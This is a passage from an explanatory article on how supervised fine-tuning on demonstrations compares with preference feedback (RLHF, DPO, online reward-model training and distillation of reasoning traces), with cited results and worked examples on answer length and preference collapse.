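P is the percentage of test questions the model gets right, D is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the curve gives 36% after 100 demonstrations, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each tenfold increase in demonstrations multiplies the score by about 1.35, compared with only 1.10 in coding, where b is 23.43. The law can't hold indefinitely, since the GSM8K curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 demonstrations. The models showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of problems used to check whether GSM8K had leaked into pretraining.

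The team then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. A hundred demonstrations removed most formatting errors, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the dataset grew. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models learned more than a format. The paper also reports that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, but in mathematics the two correlations are similar (r² of 0.98 and 0.93) and come from only four versions of the model.

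To see how this would have shown up in chat ratings, the team trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 demonstrations of the task. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers, using the LIMA team's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA copy | Accuracy, task copy | Judge preferred LIMA copy | Judge preferred task copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
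| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On math problems, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the copy fine-tuned on LIMA, even though its answers were usually wrong. This is probably because LIMA's demonstrations read like a helpful assistant's answers, while GSM8K's are terse chains of sub-questions that end in a bare number. On multihop questions, however, the judge preferred the more accurate copy, so ratings do sometimes reflect gains in reasoning.

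These results don't rule out elicitation. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. Better base models also stayed ahead at every dataset size, as expected if pretraining largely determines what fine-tuning can achieve.

### What a new output layer can reproduce

Another way to test the hypothesis is to let a base model change only its choice of words, and see how much of an assistant's improvement it can match. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did this by training only the model's last step. At each position, the inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and an output matrix W converts h into a score for every token. The team froze everything in the base model and trained a correction to W:

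scores = (W + ΔW) h

Chen and colleagues chose the correction that brought the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of its aligned chat version. The correction can make the model more likely to open with "To find" than with a heading mark, but it can't change how the model relates one part of a problem to another, because h stays the same. They call whatever the correction captures "superficial knowledge".

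On the Llama models, the correction fully reproduced the chat models' results on toxicity and harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of good answers on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Maths: base | Maths: new output layer | Maths: aligned | Truthfulness: base | Truthfulness: new output layer | Truthfulness: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
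| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 33 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen-3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 40 | 65 | 74 |

The new output layer recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement in mathematics. It did better on truthfulness, where the gap for the smallest Llama model was only two questions out of 100. In one mathematics example, the base model added up the prices per dozen of three kinds of pastry and left out how many dozen the customer bought. With the new output layer, it set up the problem correctly and got the three subtotals right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total of $694.

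The remaining gap includes any effects of RLHF as well as SFT, because the Llama chat models had undergone both. It also doesn't measure how much information the deeper changes contained. The correction for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million numbers, whereas Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by training 13 numbers that acted on its inner layers. Those 13 numbers are deep by Chen and colleagues' definition but superficial by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that alignment changes more than the last layer, but changes to the inner layers can still be very small.

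### Imitating ChatGPT

If demonstrations can teach skills, a weak model should learn them from a strong model's answers. By early 2023, developers had fine-tuned many open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had shared online.

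Crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good. The imitation had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

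The imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of academic knowledge and coding. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Part of that drop may be due to the format of the answers, since the test required an exact match and the model had learned to answer conversationally.

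Narrow imitation worked much better. The same model scored 27% after training on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. The test questions were different, and the pairs can hardly have contained the facts needed to answer them, so much of the gain probably came from learning to state briefly what the model already knew. Gudibande and colleagues likewise saw fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge it already had. They concluded that only a better base model or an unwieldy amount of imitation data could close the gap with ChatGPT.

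### Copying long reasoning

Two years later, imitation did produce large gains in accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples made with the reasoning model R1. The fine-tuned models received no reward training. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, the 7-billion model 55.5% and the 32-billion model 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored 9.3%.

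DeepSeek did not publish the students' scores before this training. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports scores before and after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million demonstrations in mathematics, code and science, with reasoning generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 69.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent coding problems) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
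| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple-choice part) | 12.7% | 10.2% |

The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, the documentation of a similar model, warns that AIME scores vary a lot between runs because the test has only 30 problems. On GPQA, the starting score is about what a model would get by guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from giving answers the grader could read. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student at 33.2% on GPQA, against 49.1% in DeepSeek's own tests. Such problems can't account for a rise from 8% to 53% in a mathematics competition.

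Since 2023, developers had gained the two things that Gudibande and colleagues had said would be needed. The Qwen models had much stronger pretraining in mathematics than LLaMA, and the datasets had become far larger. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competitions. At half that length, 1.2 million demonstrations would contain about 5 billion tokens, roughly 35 times as many as the largest imitation set of 2023.

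The content of the demonstrations probably mattered too. An ordinary ChatGPT answer gives a conclusion, which is of little use for the next question. A reasoning trace also shows when to check a step or abandon an approach, and a model can apply that to other problems. The new datasets also focused on the subjects of the tests, much like the data used in the successful narrow imitation. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields, did not improve. The 2023 finding that imitation adds little general knowledge may therefore still hold.

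These results also complicate the claim that a thousand demonstrations are enough. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on an earlier dataset from the same project, with 17,000 demonstrations, scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than the model Guha and colleagues started from. Later datasets with 114,000 and about a million demonstrations raised the score to 29.3% and 60.7%. The recipe also improved between datasets, but performance rose with size even when the team kept the recipe fixed and increased the number of demonstrations from 316 to 31,600. The successes with about a thousand demonstrations came from models with 32 billion parameters, so smaller models may need far more demonstrations.

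Two other findings fit elicitation better. Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain, and s1 had also succeeded despite training on many incorrect solutions. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, whose reasoning produced better students than R1's even though R1 scored 23 points higher on questions from India's engineering entrance exam. *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026) found the same pattern with newer models on a test of learning from material in the prompt. Its strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0% but produced the weakest student (19.7%), while a Qwen model that scored 23.9% produced the best (22.8%). If students simply took over a teacher's skills, a stronger teacher should have helped more. A student may instead benefit most from reasoning it can already nearly follow.

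A comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* is harder to explain on the elicitation view. After more than 10,000 steps of reward training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same family and size fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. Reward training makes a model practise what it can already produce, so the simplest explanation of the gap is that R1's text contained methods the smaller model rarely or never found for itself. However, the reward training may have been inefficient, and many more attempts might have uncovered those methods.

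### Whether the early examples do most of the work

Lambert makes the main reply from the elicitation side, arguing that most of the improvement comes early. Lambert's reply concerned 14 million question–solution pairs, covering about 600,000 different questions, that Toshniwal, Du and colleagues released with *OpenMathInstruct-2* (2024). After fine-tuning on these pairs, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 51.9% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the 15.9-point difference comes from the training that followed.

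But "early" refers to far more data here than it did for LIMA. The dataset sizes marked on the paper's scaling graph are 1, 2, 5 and 14.3 million examples, so even the smallest is a thousand times as large as LIMA's. A gain that takes hundreds of thousands of worked solutions only weakly supports the idea that a few examples are enough.

Diminishing returns don't favour either side. On the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B, the first 100 demonstrations bring the GSM8K score to 36%, and the next 7,400 add 27 points. A model could produce this curve by learning to use an old ability or by acquiring a new skill, since practice often helps most at the start. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra takes a middle position, and argues that a little SFT gives a model the habit of reasoning in steps, even if the steps are often wrong, and that more SFT does help, but the gains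 are small for what the data costs.

### A skill missing from the pretraining data

A conclusive test of whether fine-tuning teaches new skills would need a skill that was absent from pretraining. Researchers could invent one, or they could pick a model whose pretraining data is public and search that data to check that the skill is absent. The test problems would also have to differ from the demonstrations in more than the numbers.

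New test questions aren't enough to show that fine-tuning taught a new skill, because the model may have learned the skill in pretraining. Guha and colleagues started from a model that Alibaba released before the 2025 AIME, so it can't have memorised those problems, but it had surely seen plenty of algebra. Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model about news events from after its pretraining cutoff, but those were facts rather than skills. DeepSeek came closer to testing a new skill with Qwen2-Math-7B, which dates from August 2024, before the first reasoning model appeared. DeepSeek chose it because it would not have seen long reasoning traces. After reward training, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, but the experiment didn't test whether demonstrations would have done the same.

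*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) partially tests whether SFT teaches new skills. It trained models on word problems that a program had generated with full solutions, then tested them on new problems of the same kind and on HotpotQA, a set of real questions that require combining facts. The paper concludes that SFT can overfit to the artificial problems and fail to teach models to combine facts, whereas reward training on artificial problems improved performance on real ones. This is evidence against the view that SFT teaches general skills, but the models were already familiar with the arithmetic in the problems, so the skill was not new to them.

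### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for new skills in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on mathematics, logical inference, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. It compared each copy's activations with the original model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

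By this measure, SFT barely changed the model. After 2,000 mathematics examples, the similarity was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.968 at layer 22 of 26. Chopra found larger changes after passing the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks them down into a few active features from a large dictionary, many of which people can label. The similarity between the active features was 0.894 at layer 7 and 0.708 at layer 22. For logical inference, it was 0.557 at layer 22. Some of the affected features were unrelated to the task, so the changes extended beyond what the demonstrations covered.

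After mathematics training, a single direction accounted for 68% of the variation in the change at layer 7. This fits the evidence that training a few parameters can greatly alter a model's behaviour. The lower similarity between features is harder to interpret. A feature switches on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can switch many features on or off.

Gemma 3 1B was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment also leaves out the step from base model to assistant. The dictionary Chopra used was built from the original model, so it can describe a fine-tuned copy only in terms of features the original already had. To find a new skill this way, researchers would have to build a second dictionary from the fine-tuned copy and look for features with no counterpart in the first.

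## The view that demonstrations must be followed by feedback

Even if SFT can teach new skills, it may not get the best answers out of a model unless feedback follows.

### What feedback added to InstructGPT

The classic evidence comes from InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022). Labelers preferred the finished model's answers 73.4% of the time (±2 points) over those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had undergone only SFT. That rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Labelers preferred the finished model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

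The lead doesn't seem to reflect only the tastes of the labelers who supplied the training data, since labelers who had supplied none ranked the models similarly. But the extra stage also added human data. The training labelers ranked answers to more than twice as many prompts as they wrote demonstrations for, so we can't tell from the comparison what the same amount of work on further demonstrations would have achieved.

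More demonstrations don't help if they are the wrong kind, though. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the SFT model. The public collections mostly contained tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

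### Learning without negative examples

One explanation for the benefit of feedback is that demonstrations include only answers the model should give. Goldberg (2023) uses learning theory to explain why this might matter. A learner who sees only correct examples depends on the teacher's choice of examples, and a careless or hostile teacher can leave out the ones that would expose a wrong rule. The learner avoids this problem if it can try out answers and a truthful teacher tells it which are wrong.

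Suppose all the demonstrations answer medical questions, and each ends with advice to see a doctor. A model could learn to add this advice to medical answers or to every answer, since both rules fit the data. If the model adds the advice to a recipe and someone gives that answer a low rating, the rating is evidence against the broader rule. Goldberg considers this part of the case for reinforcement learning, but gives more weight to a separate argument about truthfulness.

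SFT makes undemonstrated answers less likely, whether they are good or bad. It also doesn't distinguish the good parts of a demonstration from the bad ones. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT as reinforcement learning in which every token the teacher wrote gets the same positive score. A mistake in a demonstration is therefore rewarded as much as the best sentence in it.

Developers could try to create negative examples automatically, by treating the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. A method called SPIN does this. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same average update as SFT. The method adds a term that pushes down the model's own answers, and this term averages out to zero:

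Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's weights, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the slope of their sum is zero. Lowering the probability of whatever the model happens to write therefore teaches it nothing extra on average. A rejected answer is informative when a person or program has judged it worse.

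Learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences are also less distinct than they look. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive SFT as a special case of learning an implicit reward of the same kind as DPO's. SFT moves the model in the average direction of the demonstrations, while DPO moves it along the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer. They also show that a term meant to keep the model near its starting point becomes a constant in SFT, so it has no effect on the updates. When they used a smaller learning rate for SFT to compensate, the win rate after a later round of DPO rose by up to 6 points, from 15.6% to 21.5%.

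### Judging an answer and writing one

Many people can recognise a good essay that they couldn't have written. If the same is true of labelers, their judgments contain information that their demonstrations lack.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, makes this case from experience. Many on the team had initially preferred demonstrations because each one provides a denser training signal. After collecting 27,540, the team examined 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones. The team then moved its effort to comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

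The report gives two reasons why comparisons could still help. Labelers vary in how well they write, and a model trained on their answers learns to produce the poor ones too. The best labelers' writing also limits what the model can learn by copying, whereas people can still choose the better of two answers when both are better than anything they could write.

Selecting the best of a model's own answers is enough to train it to beat the average labeler. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the range of quality in its labelers' answers. If it writes ten answers and a perfect judge picks the best, that answer will on average be better than 91% of what the labelers would write. (For N answers, the share is N/(N + 1).) Training on such answers makes the model's typical answer better than the typical demonstration, even if the model never surpasses the best labeler. To surpass all the labelers,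 the model must already write something better than any of them would at least occasionally, because preference tuning reweights answers that the model can already give.

Meta's procedure closely resembled this example. Through the fourth version of its RLHF models, the team had the model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it as if it were a demonstration. A model can therefore benefit from feedback without a special reinforcement learning algorithm, because the ordinary SFT loss is enough once a judge has chosen the answers. One side effect of selection was that the third version, trained only on answers from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed such problems by also training on top-scoring answers from all the earlier versions.

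How much a model can gain from feedback also depends on how reliably its answers are judged. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labelers on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons when they had rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7%, not much better than chance, when they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. If a model's answers become more alike as they improve, judgments between them will probably become less informative.

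### Which features made an answer good

A demonstration might be accurate, polite and divided into numbered points, but nothing in it shows which of these qualities readers care about. Morris and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why SFT needed much larger updates than reward training. A varied dataset helps, because features that most answers share affect the model more than the quirks of a few. But the model would also copy a common feature that readers dislike, such as an irritating stock phrase that nine in ten labelers used to begin their answers.

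Comparisons can separate some of these features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with f₁ measuring accuracy, f₂ measuring politeness, and so on. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference in reward counts:

r(a) − r(b) = w₁[f₁(a) − f₁(b)] + w₂[f₂(a) − f₂(b)] + …

If two answers are equally polite, the choice between them is evidence only about their other features. With enough varied pairs, a reward model could give an irritating phrase a negative weight even if most labelers use it. This requires the features to vary separately. If the more accurate answer in each pair also tends to be longer, we can't tell from the choices whether people value accuracy or length.

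A model can also pick up the wrong features from good comparisons. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to train an ordinary reward model, which has a separate output for the score, and a DPO language model, whose own probabilities provide the score. The ordinary reward model usually ranked answers more accurately when they were paraphrased or translated, although the DPO model did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code. The researchers traced the difference to the DPO model's greater reliance on particular tokens. Raising its score for one answer can leave the score unchanged, or even lower it, for another answer that means the same thing.

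### Why a separate reward model helps

Developers often get better results by fitting a reward model to comparisons and then training against it than by using DPO on the same comparisons. This is harder to explain, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and having the language model write new answers doesn't add any.

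Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal assumptions, DPO and training with a reward model lead to the same result. They call DPO offline and training with a reward model online, because only the second has the language model write new answers during training.

The proof uses the reward that DPO derives from a language model p:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / ref(y | x)]

Suppose that the available reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the available language models. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a language model to them. If p* is the language model that best fits the comparisons, the best reward model is the reward that p* defines. Online training then maximises this reward with the usual penalty, so the solution is again proportional to ref × exp(r/β). Substituting the reward gives:

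ref × exp(log [p* / ref]) = p*

Online training thus ends at the same p* that offline training reaches directly. This result assumes that both methods find the exact optimum and that the available language models include the best possible solutions.

In practice, online training does better than offline training. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports experiments on summarising text with Pythia, a family of small open models. Each model's score was how often GPT-4o judged its summary better than a human-written one. To make the comparison fair, the team used the same preference data, SFT model and DPO loss for both methods. For the online method, the language model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the language model was trained with DPO on the top and bottom ones.

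| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Adding comparisons, even offline, produced the largest gain, raising the win rate by about 24 points. Online training starting from the SFT model added another 6 points, with no more training steps than offline DPO.

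The team tested five explanations for the online lead and found evidence that none of them is the whole story:

- Fresh answers from the model are valuable in themselves.
- Offline training doesn't keep the model close enough to the reference model.
- Online training is an easier optimisation problem.
- A reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a language model can.
- Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers.

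Online training kept its lead when the team changed the source of the answers, the labeler and the size of the model. Reward models generalised better to unfamiliar answers, but they also did better on new comparisons between familiar kinds of answers, which suggests that reward models are easier to learn.

Swamy and colleagues therefore favour a sixth explanation. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and a rule for recognising a good summary may be simpler than a procedure for writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn to recognise good summaries but not to write them. Online training then considers only language models that are optimal according to some simple rule for scoring outputs, whereas offline training searches among all language models, including many that fit the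 comparisons but that no such rule would rate highly.

Several experiments fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the language model chose among the language model's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the language model, and a larger one brought no visible improvement. The account also predicts that the online lead will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. When the task was to write a two-word summary, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the team scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written summary that the models couldn't see. A judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training didn't help here, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.354 for offline DPO.

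However, the hidden-summary test has a simpler interpretation. A reward model that can't see the reference judges poorly, so training against it shouldn't help, whether or not judging is easy in principle. The experiments also covered only summarisation with fairly small models, so the online lead may differ in size on other tasks or with larger models.

Razin and colleagues challenge the related idea that DPO models judge responses poorly because they must also learn to write them. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The DPO version distinguished correct from incorrect routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but it never produced a correct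 route itself.

They also prove that this can happen in general, because the reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. If the probability of a correct answer rises from one in a billion to one in 7 million, the reward is high enough to identify it easily, but the model will still almost never write it. DPO can therefore train a model to judge answers without training it to write them, which contradicts part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation. The practical case for online training remains, because a developer who wants good answers needs a model that can write them, not just recognise them.

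### When better demonstrations are enough

All these arguments assume that judging adds something beyond what the demonstrators can write. This assumption is weaker when another language model provides both the demonstrations and the judgments. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that developers often used GPT-3.5 to write demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to judge answers. Feedback might then appear effective only because it came from the stronger model.

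Researchers fine-tuned several open base models on the same set of user prompts. In the feedback version, they trained each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as the judge. For most of the base models, this raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well as the feedback version or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the feedback version, feedback added little or nothing to SFT. The same pattern held with Claude in place of GPT-4.

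The test favoured feedback, because the same model judged the training answers and the final comparison. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the models being trained rarely wrote answers good enough to learn from. They illustrate this with an artificial problem with 100 possible answers of different quality. The teacher's answers are centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. The student does better by copying the teacher than by learning from 500,000 judged pairs of its own answers, because those pairs contain no high-quality answers to reinforce.

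Sharma and colleagues caution against extending this result to human feedback. Writing a detailed answer is hard work for people, and hired labelers may lack the knowledge or incentive to do it well, but they can still prefer a detailed answer to a weaker one. A language model can write a detailed answer with little computation. Comparing two answers may even take more, because the model has to read both.

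Meta's results raise a similar doubt about how much RLHF adds. *Llama 2* graphs the reward scores of successive versions of the model and interprets them as showing that RLHF gradually removed the worst answers. But the SFT model trained on Meta's own demonstrations already scored close to the RLHF versions, and far above another SFT model that was apparently trained on a mixture including public datasets. On this graph, better demonstrations seem to account for more of the improvement than feedback does. Some of the remaining improvement may have come from training the model on its own text, which can reduce compounding errors, rather than from the model surpassing the labelers.

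The later gains in the graph may still have been important. Even a small reward gap can mean a clear preference, and removing a few terrible answers can matter to users without changing the average much. The scores also come from reward models, so they measure people's opinions only indirectly.

### Weak demonstrators and reliable judges

Feedback adds most when the model sometimes produces better answers than the demonstrator writes and the judge can recognise them. Human labelers can often recognise better answers than they write, because judging is easier for them than writing. GPT-4 could recognise better answers than GPT-3.5 wrote, and its feedback added much more to models trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations than to models trained on GPT-4's own.

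A weaker model may not need feedback if it can learn from a strong demonstrator. For example, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning learned more than a similar model did from its own reward training. Developers of the strongest models have no better model to copy, so they need judgments or checks that remain reliable when an answer is better than any demonstration they could obtain. A program that tests code can provide such a check even if the demonstrators were excellent, but a reward model that can barely distinguish two good answers offers little further improvement.

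When demonstrations and judgments are both available, the exact balance may not matter much. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) divided fixed budgets of up to 15,000 examples between SFT and later training, mostly DPO. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, following instructions, summarisation and helpfulness. For most tasks, the splits that came within 10% of the best result covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This margin is generous, since a score of 54% would fall within it if the best score were 60%. The main analysis also assumes that a demonstration and a judgment cost the same, which is unlikely when people write long answers.

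## Concise or verbose: what each method learns about length

People who write long answers may still prefer to read short ones. Length is easy to count, so it shows more clearly than most qualities how training a model to copy answers differs from training it to learn which answers readers prefer.

### The same 60% in two kinds of data

Suppose a prompt has a concise answer and a verbose one that are equally accurate. Six in ten labelers write the concise answer as their demonstration, and the rest write the verbose one. SFT minimizes its loss by matching these proportions, so the trained model is concise about 60% of the time.

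Developers then show readers one answer of each kind, and 60% choose the concise one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap behind this split is

r(concise) − r(verbose) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

In the ideal solution for preference tuning, an answer's new probability is proportional to its SFT probability times exp(reward/β). The odds of a concise answer (its probability divided by that of a verbose one) therefore become

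new odds = SFT odds × exp(0.405/β) = 1.5 × 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 1, the odds of a concise answer are 2.25 to 1, so the model is concise 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds are about 86 to 1 and the model is concise 99% of the time. SFT trains the model to reproduce the 60% proportion. In preference tuning, the same 60% serves as evidence that concise answers are slightly better, and when β is small, even a slight advantage leads the model to answer concisely almost every time.

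Now suppose only 30% of the demonstrations are concise, perhaps because the labelers thought their employer wanted thorough answers, while 60% of readers still prefer concise ones. After SFT, the model gives concise answers 30% of the time. Preference tuning raises this to only 39% when β is 1, so most answers are still verbose, but to 96% when β is 0.1.

### Why a lower temperature isn't a substitute

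Developers can also make a model more decisive without further training by lowering its sampling temperature, T. The sampling program divides the model's scores by T before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If a single early token decides whether the answer will be concise, this also raises the odds of a concise answer to the power 1/T.

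The table compares the two approaches. Readers prefer concise answers 60% of the time in every case.

| Method | Concise answers if 60% of demonstrations are concise | Concise answers if 30% are |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 30% |
| SFT, temperature 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| SFT, temperature 0.1 | 98% | 0.02% |
| Preference tuning, β = 1 | 69% | 39% |
| Preference tuning, β = 0.1 | 99% | 96% |

When demonstrators and readers agree, halving the temperature has exactly the same effect as preference tuning with β at 1. But lowering the temperature moves the model further from what readers want if the two groups disagree, because it only makes the model produce more of what the demonstrators wrote most often.

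### When demonstrations are enough

The demonstrators in the example disagree with one another, which makes SFT look worse than it often is. If they all wrote concise answers, SFT would produce a concise model without any comparisons. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that consistent demonstrations can teach concise paragraphs or a professional tone directly, and he advises adding preference tuning only to fix a measured failure that comparisons capture well.

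SFT can also learn different lengths for different prompts. Suppose half the prompts contain the word "briefly" and always have concise demonstrations, while only 20% of the other demonstrations are concise. Overall, 60% are concise, as before, but the model can now learn when to be brief. It can't do this if the difference depends on something missing from the prompt, such as which labeler wrote the answer.

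Comparisons show where a limit lies better than demonstrations do. A single 80-word demonstration doesn't show whether 120 words would also have been fine. If readers reject an otherwise equally good 120-word answer in favor of the 80-word one, the model gets evidence about that difference. Raschka notes that this works only if the two answers differ only in length.

### Readers in the minority

The 40% of readers who chose the verbose answer may always want more detail. SFT on the first set of demonstrations gives the majority the kind of answer they want 60% of the time and the minority 40% of the time, for an average of 52%. Preference tuning with β at 0.1 raises the average to 60%, because the majority then get what they want 99% of the time, but the minority's rate falls to 1%.

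There may also be no minority, and each reader may pick the concise answer about 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry can't distinguish the two cases, so developers would need to record who made each choice.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". They show that the ideal solution generally reproduces the readers' split only when β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Even a perfect reward model doesn't remove the distortion, because the solution still includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. We can't tell from that finding alone which stage of training caused the skew.

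Their remedy replaces the penalty for diverging from the reference model with a bonus for varied answers. The ideal probability of an answer is then proportional to exp(reward), so 60% of answers in the example would be concise regardless of what the demonstrators wrote. In practice, this version failed to produce natural language, so the team kept the old penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability. On Llama-2-7B, the change reduced the average divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

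This is weak evidence that the method restores lost variety. In the runs with β at 0.1, output entropy was 0.82 to 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of ordinary RLHF. The answers were also much longer, at 207 to 256 tokens compared with 131.

Length also affects the divergence measure, because it compares the probabilities of two particular texts. If the average token has a probability of one half, a given 50-token answer is about a million billion times as probable as a given 100-token answer. The model might still write 100-token answers just as often, since there are so many more possible ones. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model nearly always put almost all of the probability on one answer in a pair, and they suspect that differences in length were responsible. Sampling many answers and counting the detailed ones would be a better test of whether a model produces too few detailed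 answers for the readers who want them.

Even perfect matching wouldn't help the minority much. If the model is concise 60% of the time at random, readers again get the kind of answer they want only 52% of the time on average. Variety helps readers who ask for several answers and pick one. Everyone else would benefit more from indicating what they want, for example by stating a preference in the prompt.

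### How a small bias becomes a large one

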